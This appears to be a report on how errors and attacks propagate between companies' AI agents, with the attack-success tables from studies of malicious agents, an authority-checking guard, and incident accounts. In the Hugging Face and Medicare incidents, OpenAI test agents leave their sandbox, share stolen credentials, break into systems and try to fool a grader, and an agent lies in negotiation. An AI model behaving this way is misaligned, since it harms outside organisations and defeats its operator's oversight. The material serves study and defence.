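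Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 digital wallets linked to registered agents that advertised MCP services. About 74% had sent at least one transaction in 2026. Nearly all the transactions the researchers could classify were transfers or trades of digital tokens. This activity doesn't show that the agents had worked for one another.

### How long are real chains?

There appears to be no published measurement of how many companies a typical chain includes. Such a study would be hard because each operator usually sees only its direct neighbors. Public payment records show that one account paid another, but not whether the seller then hired a third company to do the work.

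The best evidence of chains with more than two companies comes from tool servers. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 live MCP servers in detail and found that 81 of them, or 68%, connected to another outside service on the user's behalf. Such a chain can include three companies: the agent's operator, the tool server's operator and the company behind the outside service.

That 68% may not hold for tool servers in general. The researchers chose servers that used OAuth logins and let new client software register automatically, then dropped those they could not test. The excluded servers included 316 behind strict corporate access controls, where business chains may be more common. The researchers also tested what the servers could connect to but did not follow customers' tasks through them.

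*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyzed 7,244 sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which the agent used at least one tool. The agent started a second agent in only 7.8% of these sessions, and none of those second agents started another. These hand-offs took place inside a single product, so they don't show how often a supplier's agent would call a warehouse company's agent.

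### Who governs the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, now hosts both A2A and MCP. It launched in December 2025 with Anthropic's MCP, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (Constellation Research, *Agentic AI Foundation launches with MCP, other AI agent standards*, 2025). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project moved to the new foundation in August 2026.

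The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports the standards, had 305 member organizations by October 22, including Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation, according to its press release (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership doesn't show how many tasks an organization's agents exchange with others. As Rijo notes, A2A has no central operator, so no single network has logs that could be used to count them all.

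The shared home has not led to one common standard. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other protocols, including Agentic Resource Discovery, which was written by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face and launched in summer 2026. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to Branscombe as a "land grab". A chain can use several of these protocols, so even a complete count of A2A tasks would miss some of the work that passes between companies.

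## How do mistakes and attacks pass from one company's agent to the next?

Mistakes usually pass between companies in messages that look normal. The receiving agent can check who sent a message and whether its format is right, but it often can't tell whether the sender meant something different from what it understood, or whether the message is out of date. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In simulations, one bad agent often ruined the work of a whole team, although agents later in the chain caught some of the faults.

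### One word with two meanings

Two agents can exchange a correctly formatted message and interpret it differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that can mean something different at each company. They call this a silent failure because each agent simply acts on its own interpretation.

Suppose the factory orders its 200 pumps with a deadline of March 31. The factory wants the pumps to arrive by then, but the supplier's software treats a deadline as the last day for shipping. The sales agent confirms the order, and the pumps leave on March 31 and arrive four days later. Both companies' logs contain the order and the confirmation, and the supplier's log also records a shipment that was on time by its software's definition.

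An investigator could not find the cause by combining the two logs, because their messages match. The investigator would have to find out how each company's software defines a deadline, and neither company sent its definition to the other.

A misunderstanding about the word "authorised" could cost more. The factory's agent might mark an order as authorised once a manager approves the request, while the supplier takes the word to mean that the factory has committed to pay. The supplier could then start building pumps that the factory's finance department may still refuse to pay for.

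*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains that A2A does not require a fixed vocabulary. Agents describe their inputs and outputs in ordinary language and structured formats, and the receiving agent can ask about an ambiguous request. Companies can also add adapters that match different names for the same thing. But an agent has little reason to ask about a deadline that looks clear, and such an adapter could miss a single name with two meanings.

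*AgentAsk* (2025) classifies 824 errors at hand-offs between agents and describes two related problems. In a "data gap", a message leaves out a unit, a condition or an exception, and later agents build on a wrong assumption. In "referential drift", agents use the same name or record key for different things. After three rounds of bargaining, for example, the factory and the supplier might mean different documents by "the revised offer". The study covers teams of agents in general, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur between companies.

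Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree in advance on the meaning of important terms. A shared message format can require every order to include a deadline, but it can't make both companies define "deadline" the same way. The companies should also agree on how to settle disputes over meaning. Otherwise, each can sincerely insist that its agent acted correctly.

### A check on an earlier offer

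An agent can also rely on a valid approval that covers the wrong version of a document, as in the case of the revised offer from Eberhardt and Habiba. In the pump purchase, the three companies would have these records:

| Event | Factory | Supplier | Compliance firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier offers pumps with the standard seal | Yes | Yes | Only the copy it receives for checking |
| The compliance agent approves that offer | Yes | No | Yes |
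| The supplier revises the offer, with a cheaper seal | Yes | Yes | No |
| The factory accepts the revised offer | Yes | Yes | No |

Every entry in the compliance firm's log and the supplier's log is correct, so neither company has a reason to suspect a problem.

The factory has all four records, but its agent could still miss the mismatch. If the verdict shows only that the supplier's pumps passed, and the agent's instructions are to look for an approval before buying, the agent will find one and go ahead.

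Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a valid mandate does not show that a later acceptance refers to the version of the offer the mandate was meant to cover. The records may also not show that the supplier has reserved stock for the revised order. If every approval and acceptance identified the exact version of the offer, the factory's software could block a purchase when the versions differed.

Restrictions can also weaken as agents summarize them for one another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests five ways of rewording a firm restriction before the next agent acts on it. One shortens the message, another leaves an unresolved approval for a later agent to handle, and another cites past approval of a similar case. In the pump purchase, "do not buy until compliance approves this offer" could become "compliance has approved this supplier before". The next agent's log would show that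 it followed the instructions it received.

### Authority that changed after the check

In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical server purchase, the agent relied on a $20,000 limit that its company had since cut to $10,000. Server maintenance had stretched the negotiation over several days, and the company changed the limit during that time.

The buyer's log correctly shows that its agent stayed within the limit it looked up, and the seller's log correctly shows an accepted offer. But the buyer's access system shows that the limit fell before the deal closed. The buyer can discover the mistake by comparing the times in its two systems, but the seller can't see either.

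By then, the seller may have shipped the goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors. The buyer can't undo the deal alone and would have to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation just before it commits to the final deal. Both agents could also send a structured statement of the terms for their companies to review. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel if these checks failed, but it would make every seller wait longer for a firm order.

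### A poor deal that looks correct

A company can also lose money even when its agent uses accurate information and stays within its authority. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), from the business software association MACH Alliance, describes a prototype built by one of the association's working groups. In the prototype, a fictional retailer needs 100 tents and will pay up to $94 each. Its agent rejects one of four suppliers because of bad credentials, then negotiates with the other three at the same time over A2A.

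The builders found that their agent needed a rule to wait for every supplier's final answer. Without the rule, the first supplier to reply with an acceptable price would win the order, even if another was about to offer less. The logs would show a verified supplier, valid messages and a price within the limit. In the standard run, waiting let the agent choose an offer of $91.68 over one of $92.24.

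The builders noticed another problem only when they repeated the negotiation. In an early version, the buyer's agent had no competitive offer to use as leverage. It paid $91.88 per tent on average, and the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. Each run looked successful on its own because the price was within the limit.

Each company in the prototype keeps a signed record of its half of every conversation. Together, the buyer's and supplier's records can prove what they agreed, but not whether the buyer could have paid less. The buyer might find that out from its negotiations with the other suppliers, but the winning supplier can't see those negotiations. The same working group built all the agents, so the prices illustrate how such a fault works but don't show how often real buyers overpay.

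### What one bad agent can do

An attacker can cause many of the same failures deliberately. Reid and colleagues also describe "cascading infection", in which agents spread malicious instructions through the messages they send each other. Each company might notice only a small oddity in its own logs, such as an unexpected request to an outside service.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much harm one bad agent can do to a team. They used tasks from HiddenBench, a set of 65 that Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. The tasks build on psychology experiments in which each group member knows something the others don't, and the group must combine this knowledge to find the right answer.

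In a task of this kind, four agents might have to choose a pump supplier. All four know that one supplier is the cheapest, but only one knows that this supplier has lost its safety certificate. If that agent does not share the fact, or another agent drops it from a summary, the team will probably make the wrong choice.

Laws and colleagues tested teams of four agents with no central coordinator. Each agent did part of the task and passed the rest to an agent of its choice, until one returned an answer to the user. For each attack, the researchers ran 20 tasks five times and picked one agent at random to misbehave.

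Older models had struggled with HiddenBench even when every agent was honest. Without an attacker, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol answered 91% of the runs correctly, compared with 38% for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model.

The bad agent could see only the original task, the work that had reached it, and a list of the other agents and their skills. It could not look inside the other agents or read the messages they sent one another, and none of them colluded with it.

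The researchers tested three kinds of harm: wrong answers, wasted resources and leaked information.

| Harm | What the bad agent did | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Gave the user a false answer | 100% of tasks failed | 100% |
| Wrong answers | Changed the task for the agents after it | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | Got another agent to give a false answer | 86% | 91% |
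| Wrong answers | Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |
| Wasted resources | Padded the task with extra text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 1.5 times |
| Wasted resources | Made all work pass through itself | 5.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Wasted resources | Kept sending the task to the weakest agent | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |
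| Leaked information | Obtained another agent's records of similar past tasks | 94% leaked | 55% |
| Leaked information | Obtained another agent's hidden instructions | 1% | 33% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and operators usually pay for them. The leakage figures measure how closely the stolen text matched the original.

These rates include only runs in which the bad agent received the task, which happened 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. The failure rates also exclude tasks that the team got wrong without an attacker. For example, when the bad agent used gpt-6.1-sol and gave false answers directly, it ruined every task it received, but it received only 71% of the tasks that the team could otherwise solve. The attack therefore ruined about 71% of those tasks overall.

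Giving a false answer directly worked every time, but it made the bad agent the obvious suspect. Passing on a false intermediate result worked less often but was harder to trace to the bad agent, because another agent could give the wrong answer. In a cross-company chain, the user might then blame a company whose agent had worked correctly with bad information. The stronger model resisted this second attack better than the weaker one.

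An attack that wastes resources can be hard to notice if the user still gets a correct answer. With gpt-6.1-sol, the teams answered correctly in 74% to 84% of runs during these attacks. When the bad agent added extra text, every later agent had to process it. If those agents belonged to different companies, each company would pay for part of the waste and might see only an unusually long request.

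Leaks reduced accuracy even less, from 91% without an attack to 83% when the bad agent targeted one agent's past tasks and 90% when it targeted everyone's. A company might therefore get the result it wanted without learning that its agent had revealed details of earlier jobs.

The leakage rates may not apply to companies that protect their records more carefully. The honest agents used the test system's ordinary prompts and could retrieve their own past tasks while working. Laws and colleagues attribute the 1% leakage rate for hidden instructions to gpt-6.1-sol being trained to refuse requests for them. This suggests that specific protections for past tasks could also help, though the experiment did not test any.

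One research group ran all the agents, and every agent on a team used the same model. The experiment therefore shows what a bad agent can do with a partial view, but not how often attacks would succeed between real companies.

### From a local fault to a harmful result

Agents later in a chain can reject bad information before it affects the outcome. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) used 975 matched pairs of tasks to test how often this happens. The two versions of each task differed only in one thing that a participant controlled, such as its description of its own service. That participant behaved properly in one version and misleadingly in the other.

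The tasks covered finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel, and each had 3 to 11 participants. A third of the pairs used A2A, and another third used the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which lets agents find and call one another without a central operator. The rest used Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which sends messages through a central service. The researchers repeated the tests with three models: MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

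The attacker was always an ordinary participant with valid credentials. It could mislead the others through its own profile, messages and results, but it could not steal passwords or break into another agent.

In one case, a vendor asks a company to send payments to a new bank account. The company has not yet verified the request, so it should keep paying the old account. A coordinating agent has to find the service that holds the official record, but a misleading profile leads it to choose the wrong service. That service reports that the company has verified and authorized the change. The payment agent then follows its normal rule and prepares to use the new account. In the matched version, the profile is accurate, the coordinating agent chooses the right service, and the old account stays in place.

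Liu and colleagues use two rates to separate the first mistake from its effect:

- The **local success rate** is the share of completed pairs in which the attack achieved its first aim, such as getting the coordinator to choose the wrong service.
- The **consequence rate** is the share of those local successes that went on to cause harm, such as preparing a payment to the wrong account.

Multiplying the two gives the share of completed pairs in which the attack both succeeded locally and caused harm. The table shows some of the results, with ranges across the three models.

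| Attack | Protocol | Local success rate | Consequence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting false content as authoritative | ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| Presenting false content as authoritative | A2A | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
| Sending work to the wrong agent | BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |
| Sending work to the wrong agent | A2A | 96.9–99.8% | 72.5–75.0% |
| Reusing outdated or unrelated information | A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 87.1–90.0% |

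Local success was often above 90% because the protocols check identity and format, but not whether a participant has authority over a particular decision. The misleading service in the payment case had a valid identity and replied in the correct format. For false content, local success means only that the content reached the next agent, so a high rate is unsurprising.

The consequence rate varied more because it depended on how later agents responded. Some compared a claim with the task's rules or asked for more evidence. Others refused to act without a signature or other proof, and some wrote small programs to check a suspicious result. On ANP, such checks stopped most false content from affecting the outcome.

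Misrouted work was harder to stop because it could bypass the agent responsible for checking it. In one finance task, a compliance agent should have reviewed a $50,000 transfer. But the coordinator followed a third agent's suggestion to route it differently, and an unauthorized service reviewed it. That service's assessment changed the payment's status from "pending review" to "approved".

The local success rate can therefore be a misleading measure of the danger. With GLM-5.2 on ANP, false content succeeded locally in 97.3% of pairs but caused harm in only about 7%. With GPT-5.6 Terra on BCS, misrouting succeeded locally in 48.3%, but every local success caused harm.

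Deliberately reusing old information resembles the honest mistakes with the pump offer and the spending limit. When an agent on A2A accepted outdated or unrelated information, that information usually affected the result. Liu and colleagues tested only deliberate misuse, but an honest supplier's outdated approval might be just as hard to catch.

Later agents stopped many faults, but most still got through. On average, 76% of faults that succeeded locally caused harm with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80% with MiniMax-M3 and 88% with GLM-5.2. The experiments used simulated payments and records, and in most tasks the agents worked one after another. The same model often served as both agent and judge, so it could make the same mistake in both roles.

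### Checking authority before using a result

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a result has the authority needed for its intended use. A message must be both valid under the protocol and appropriate for the task. For example, a payment agent might read a supplier's message about a new bank account but not treat it as permission to send money there.

The guard runs when agents choose a participant, send work, use a result or reuse earlier information. It can allow the action, limit how later agents may use the information, request fresh proof, or reject the information and look for another source. Any limits stay attached as the information moves to other agents.

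The researchers compared 195 pairs of finance tasks with and without the guard, using MiniMax-M3. With the guard, the average local success rate fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the consequence rate from 65.5% to 31.2%. Combining the published rates for each type of attack suggests that harm fell from about 58% of completed pairs to 16%, but this is only an estimate because the published rates are averages.

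The guard also stopped some tasks from finishing. The share of pairs in which both versions finished fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%. The largest drop, from 100% to 76.7%, came in BCS tasks that tested false claims about what an agent could do. A task counted as finished if the agents produced a final result, even a wrong one. The researchers did not measure how much extra time or money the guard required.

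The guard's benefits depended on where it could act. On BCS, it stopped every attempt to misroute work, because a central service controls the routes. On ANP, 92.9% of false content still reached the next agent, but none of it caused harm. The guard halved successful misrouting on ANP, but every task that was still misrouted caused harm. The average consequence rate on ANP fell only from 53.5% to 46.5%.

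The researchers could install the guard at several points in the chain. A real company could add one to its own agents, but it would need other companies' cooperation to keep the limits in force after a hand-off. For example, the factory could check whether the compliance verdict covers the latest offer, but it couldn't make the supplier check the warehouse's claims.

### What if the agent is misaligned?

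An agent may behave badly because an outsider has hijacked it, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its operator did not intend. Laws and colleagues include hijacked agents and agents that were malicious from the start, but they chose the attacks in advance. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested whether a misaligned agent would develop such behavior on its own, so the effects on other companies must be partly inferred.

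A hijacking often leaves evidence outside the agent, such as a malicious message, web page or tool result. If the attack came through another company's message, both companies may have a copy. Misalignment doesn't require a malicious message, so the best evidence may be in the agent's reasoning.

Suppose the supplier's sales agent lies to win the order, promising 200 pumps when the warehouse is empty. The factory receives only the promise, which looks the same whether the agent lied, made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. The supplier may be able to read the agent's written reasoning, if its model vendor returns it, but that reasoning could leave out the real reason for the promise.

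Reid and colleagues describe a similar risk in negotiations. An agent may adopt a deceptive strategy that its company did not request, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. They report that researchers have observed bad-faith bargaining in simulations. The agent's company might benefit from the deal, so it could have less reason to investigate than the deceived company.

A misaligned agent that took the same actions as the bad agents in these experiments could plausibly do similar damage. But the experiments don't show how often that would happen, and both exclude bad agents that work together. Reid and colleagues note that companies may unknowingly rely on the same model. If that model were misaligned, the agent that caused a problem and the agent meant to catch it could have the same flaw.

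## What have real incidents shown?

In four well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent or agent tool from one company exposed or copied another organization's data, or got into its systems. Some of those affected learned of it only weeks later, usually from someone else. Most technical causes were ordinary, such as a missing access check or a password left in public. But in two, agents went further into other organizations' systems than their operator had intended.

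The last column counts the days from the start of each problem until the last of the main parties learned of it.

| Incident | Start | First to notice | Last to learn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana's tool server | May 1, 2025 | Asana, June 4 | Its customers, June 16 | 46 |
| A fake Postmark email tool | September 17, 2025 | Koi, a security company | The tool's users, from public warnings around September 26 | About 9, or more |
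| Hugging Face breach | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, which ran the agents, July 20 | 9 |
| Medicare data portal | June 19, 2026 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Services Australia, September 11 | 84 |

These incidents show what can go wrong when an agent or tool crosses even one company boundary. None of them involved a long chain of agents from different companies passing work to one another.

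### Asana's customers and each other's data

Asana released its MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers' agents could work with their projects and tasks. The server had a bug, apparently from the first day, that could show one company's information to users at another. Asana found the bug on June 4, took the server offline and fixed the code, according to UpGuard (2025). It told potentially affected customers on June 16. Asana estimated that it had about 1,000 such customers, as reported in Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).

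The bug exposed only the kinds of items that a user's own permissions covered. There was no sign that attackers had used it or that anyone had looked at another company's data.

Asana's customers connected their agents to a central server that Asana ran. A customer could check what its own agent had received, but only Asana could tell whether the server had sent that customer's data to somebody else, so customers had to ask Asana for the logs.

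Asana also advised customers to check the data they had received and delete anything that wasn't theirs. That made sense for privacy, but a customer who did so without keeping a record would also have deleted its evidence of the leak. It would now be hard to tell whether an agent had already copied another customer's project details into a summary or an email.

### An email tool that copied every message

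Companies use Postmark to send email. In 2025 someone copied the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions worked normally, according to Koi, the security company that found the problem. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17.

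An agent using the tool had no way to notice the extra recipient. It asked the tool to send an email, the email arrived, and the tool reported success. The users' own email logs could show the extra recipient, but the users had no reason to look until Koi told them to.

Koi's software flagged the change automatically. Koi's researchers wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept sending out emails. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

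Nobody has established how many companies lost data. Koi guessed about 300 by assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared, and one company can download a package many times. Koi also sells protection against packages like this one, so it has a reason to estimate high. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful software, confirms which version turned malicious and that it copied emails, but doesn't give the number of victims.

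### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The test ran in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21.

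For several days, each company had half of the story.

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose it was | Its test agents had taken over an internal server in early July, but not that they had since reached Hugging Face |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, was asking whether its data was safe | What Hugging Face had published the day before |
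| July 19 | Nothing new about the culprit | A monitoring tool had flagged odd activity linked to a test run |
| July 20 | The intruder's stolen credentials matched ones OpenAI had found | The same |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and rebuilt a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but it could not identify the model behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company thought the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. It reported the break-in to the police.

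When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack log with other companies' commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim's investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. Its agents had stored files in an account at a third company, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These details let the companies match their records as a shared trace ID would have, although nobody had recorded them for that purpose.

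OpenAI had missed earlier chances. According to its later technical report, an alert on June 27 led staff to a test whose agents were passing notes through an internal server, but they decided the test could continue. On July 5, after another alert, they found that agents had taken control of the server, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later. The incident managers had not understood what the notes meant, even though every relevant record belonged to their own company.

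The first public accounts also differed on how the agents got in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both the credentials and the dataset. Each company seems to have first described the part of the breach it could see best.

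During the incident, the agents also used accounts on four services run by other companies, one as a relay and another to store data. On July 28, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of such services. OpenAI's technical report identifies the storage company only as "Organization 1", so outsiders can't ask that company what its logs contain.

The Record also asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's work. OpenAI's own tool raised an alarm on July 19, but nothing then tied the activity to Hugging Face. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI could have fixed its own network and taken much longer to learn what its agents had done outside it. Most of the detail about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings.

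### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

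The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it retrieved both public and non-public data from Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.

On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

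Only about a day and a half of the delay was therefore spent in the agency's inbox. For up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, it apparently didn't know about it either. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency.

This incident involved one company's agent and another organization's system rather than a long chain, but knowledge was split as it was in the pump purchase. Neither side could have explained the whole visit from its own records. OpenAI had the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. Services Australia had whatever its portal had logged, but not the agent's task or the name of its operator.

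People still disagree about what the agent did. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. The same public code listed internal file names. Files the agent supposedly wrote to the server could have been chart images, which the portal created whenever anyone asked for a chart.

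More seriously, OpenAI told the agency in its email that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had used it to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information. On September 28, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for models that had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

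The guest entrance would explain why the agent needed no password. Finding out whether it then did more than the portal let every visitor do would require the agent's activity logs, which neither side had released when Martin wrote in late September. Services Australia's own tests support OpenAI's claim that the vulnerability existed, but they can't show how the agent used it.

The two organizations had no obvious way to reach each other, which may have mattered. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where agents work over public infrastructure with no central authority, and the Medicare portal fits that description. OpenAI wrote to the address any member of the public would have used. By contrast, Hugging Face and OpenAI already did business together, and they matched their records within a day of OpenAI finding the credentials. But a known contact doesn't guarantee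 speed, as Asana knew who its customers were and still took 12 days to tell them.

### What stays out of public view

These four cases became public because someone investigated, or happened to be monitoring at the time, and then told others. A review of old runs uncovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' wider activity in late July, after the Hugging Face breach. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, the Australian government might have waited even longer to hear about the portal.

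Outsiders have since found activity that no company had reported. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a web security service that scans pages on request. They found about 30,000 scans, made between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from AI agents. The agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access. They also tried three times to hack public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

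Some of this activity dated back to at least March 6, two months or more before the earliest previously known incident. Cable and colleagues linked part of it to agents that earlier reports had traced to OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Martin, OpenAI said much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. The company was handling the most serious cases first and expected the review to take months, so the public record will probably lean toward severe cases for some time.

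Other activity has no known operator. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list from the research lab where several of the same researchers work, includes an October case in which apparent agents searched historical newspapers through the same scanning service. Anyone can read the scans, but only the operator could explain them, and the entry lists both the operator and the model as unknown.

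Public platforms make attempted attacks much easier to count. A study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. An injection attempt is text that a person or agent writes to make any agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. The count doesn't measure how many attempts worked. To find that out, researchers would need the logs of the operators whose agents read the posts.

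Failures that involve no intruder or malicious code are the most likely to be missing from the public record. If the factory and the pump supplier mean different things by "deadline", the two companies might argue over an invoice, split the cost and never learn that their agents had misunderstood each other. Even if they worked it out, neither would have much reason to publish it. The lack of published cases is therefore very weak evidence that such failures are rare.

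The sample is skewed in other ways too. Two of the four incidents involve OpenAI, which may partly reflect how many old runs it searched and how much it published. A company that never reviewed its agents' past activity would have nothing to disclose. These cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of all cross-company tasks.

### Ordinary faults or agents' reasoning?

No agent in these four incidents misled another company's agent with normal-looking messages, the way the bad agents did in the experiments. In two of the incidents, the agents' reasoning hardly mattered. Asana's server failed to keep its customers' data separate, which is an old access control problem. The fake Postmark tool was an old kind of software supply problem, and it would have copied emails just as well for an ordinary program.

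The Hugging Face breach required both ordinary security weaknesses and unusual agents. Hugging Face users had left credentials in public, and flaws in the company's data processing let a dataset run code on its servers. OpenAI's agents found and combined these weaknesses to cheat on a test, which a simple script would not have done. OpenAI attributes this to a combination of tasks that were impossible to solve as set, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew others away from their assigned work.

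That last factor is closer to the experiments, although the messages stayed inside one company. Unlike in those scripted attacks, the agents at OpenAI began leaving each other notes without being told to, and later shared stolen credentials the same way. Misaligned agents can therefore develop this kind of behavior on their own, at least under test conditions.

The Hugging Face and Medicare agents were both internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A company that rents a model for its purchasing agent would probably see this behavior far less often. But OpenAI ran that comparison on its own models, and it doesn't cover the many ways other operators set up their agents.

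The Hugging Face case also supports an earlier worry that victims can't distinguish misaligned agents from hijacked ones. Hugging Face could study thousands of actions and still suspect a human attacker using a model that someone had tampered with. The evidence of a different motive was in the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI reports that the models wrote quite openly there about trying to fool the test's grader.

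A company can often fix its own side of a fault of access without seeing anyone else's. Hugging Face closed the holes in its data processing before it knew who had used them, and Asana repaired its server without help from its customers. A compliance firm whose verdict covers an outdated offer can't do the same, because nothing in its own systems is broken.

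## Can the agent at fault be identified afterwards?

Investigators can sometimes identify the agent at fault if they can combine detailed records from every company in the chain. In one experiment, a model usually failed to name the right agent from the protocols' ordinary records, but nearly always succeeded with much fuller records, which no single company would normally have. Other studies found that a partial record often shows that something went wrong without showing where. If two companies' logs contradict each other, there may be no way to tell which is right.

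### Three questions after a late delivery

Suppose the sales agent promises the factory 200 pumps within four weeks, but the warehouse is empty and the pumps arrive a month late. An investigator would want to know which step caused the delay, which agent took it, and which company or person had authorized that agent.

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, the search for the agent, from principal attribution, the search for whoever authorized it. An investigator can make progress on one without the other. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the July break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible.

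Even the first question can have more than one reasonable answer. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which the task could no longer succeed. If one agent makes up a fact and a later agent assigned to check it misses the error, they blame the later agent, because a proper check would have saved the task. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) instead look for the step that introduced the fault.

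The choice of rule matters more when the two agents belong to different companies. If the procurement agent was responsible for confirming the stock before paying, the factory would be at fault under the first rule and the supplier would be at fault under the second. The companies could therefore disagree about whose agent was at fault even if they agreed on every fact.

Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people labeled failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases together afterwards.

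Some failures have no single decisive step. Reid and colleagues describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions and that investigators can attribute only to the whole group of agents. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites recent research in which one failure can have several defensible attributions.

### Different identifiers, clocks and retention periods

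The late pumps show how each question can go unanswered even though every company kept a log.

To find where the wrong figure entered the chain, the investigator has to follow the order from the factory to the warehouse, and only the supplier can match the two companies' taskIds. If the supplier's agent made several stock requests that morning and the supplier didn't record which order each one was for, the investigator may not be able to trace the error.

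To identify the agent at fault, the investigator may need to know the order of events. Suppose the supplier's log shows that the sales agent promised the pumps at 10:05, and the warehouse's log shows that its agent reported empty shelves at 10:03. The sales agent seems to have ignored the report. But if the warehouse's clock was five minutes slow, its agent sent the report at 10:08, after the promise. The supplier's log may show when the report arrived, but the supplier has a stake in the answer.

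To find out who authorized the promise, the investigator needs records that may be deleted sooner than the messages. The supplier might keep its agent's messages for a year but delete records of changes to the agent's permissions after 90 days. If the factory complains in the fifth month, the supplier can still see which agent made the promise, but not which employee allowed it to sell pumps before the warehouse had confirmed the stock.

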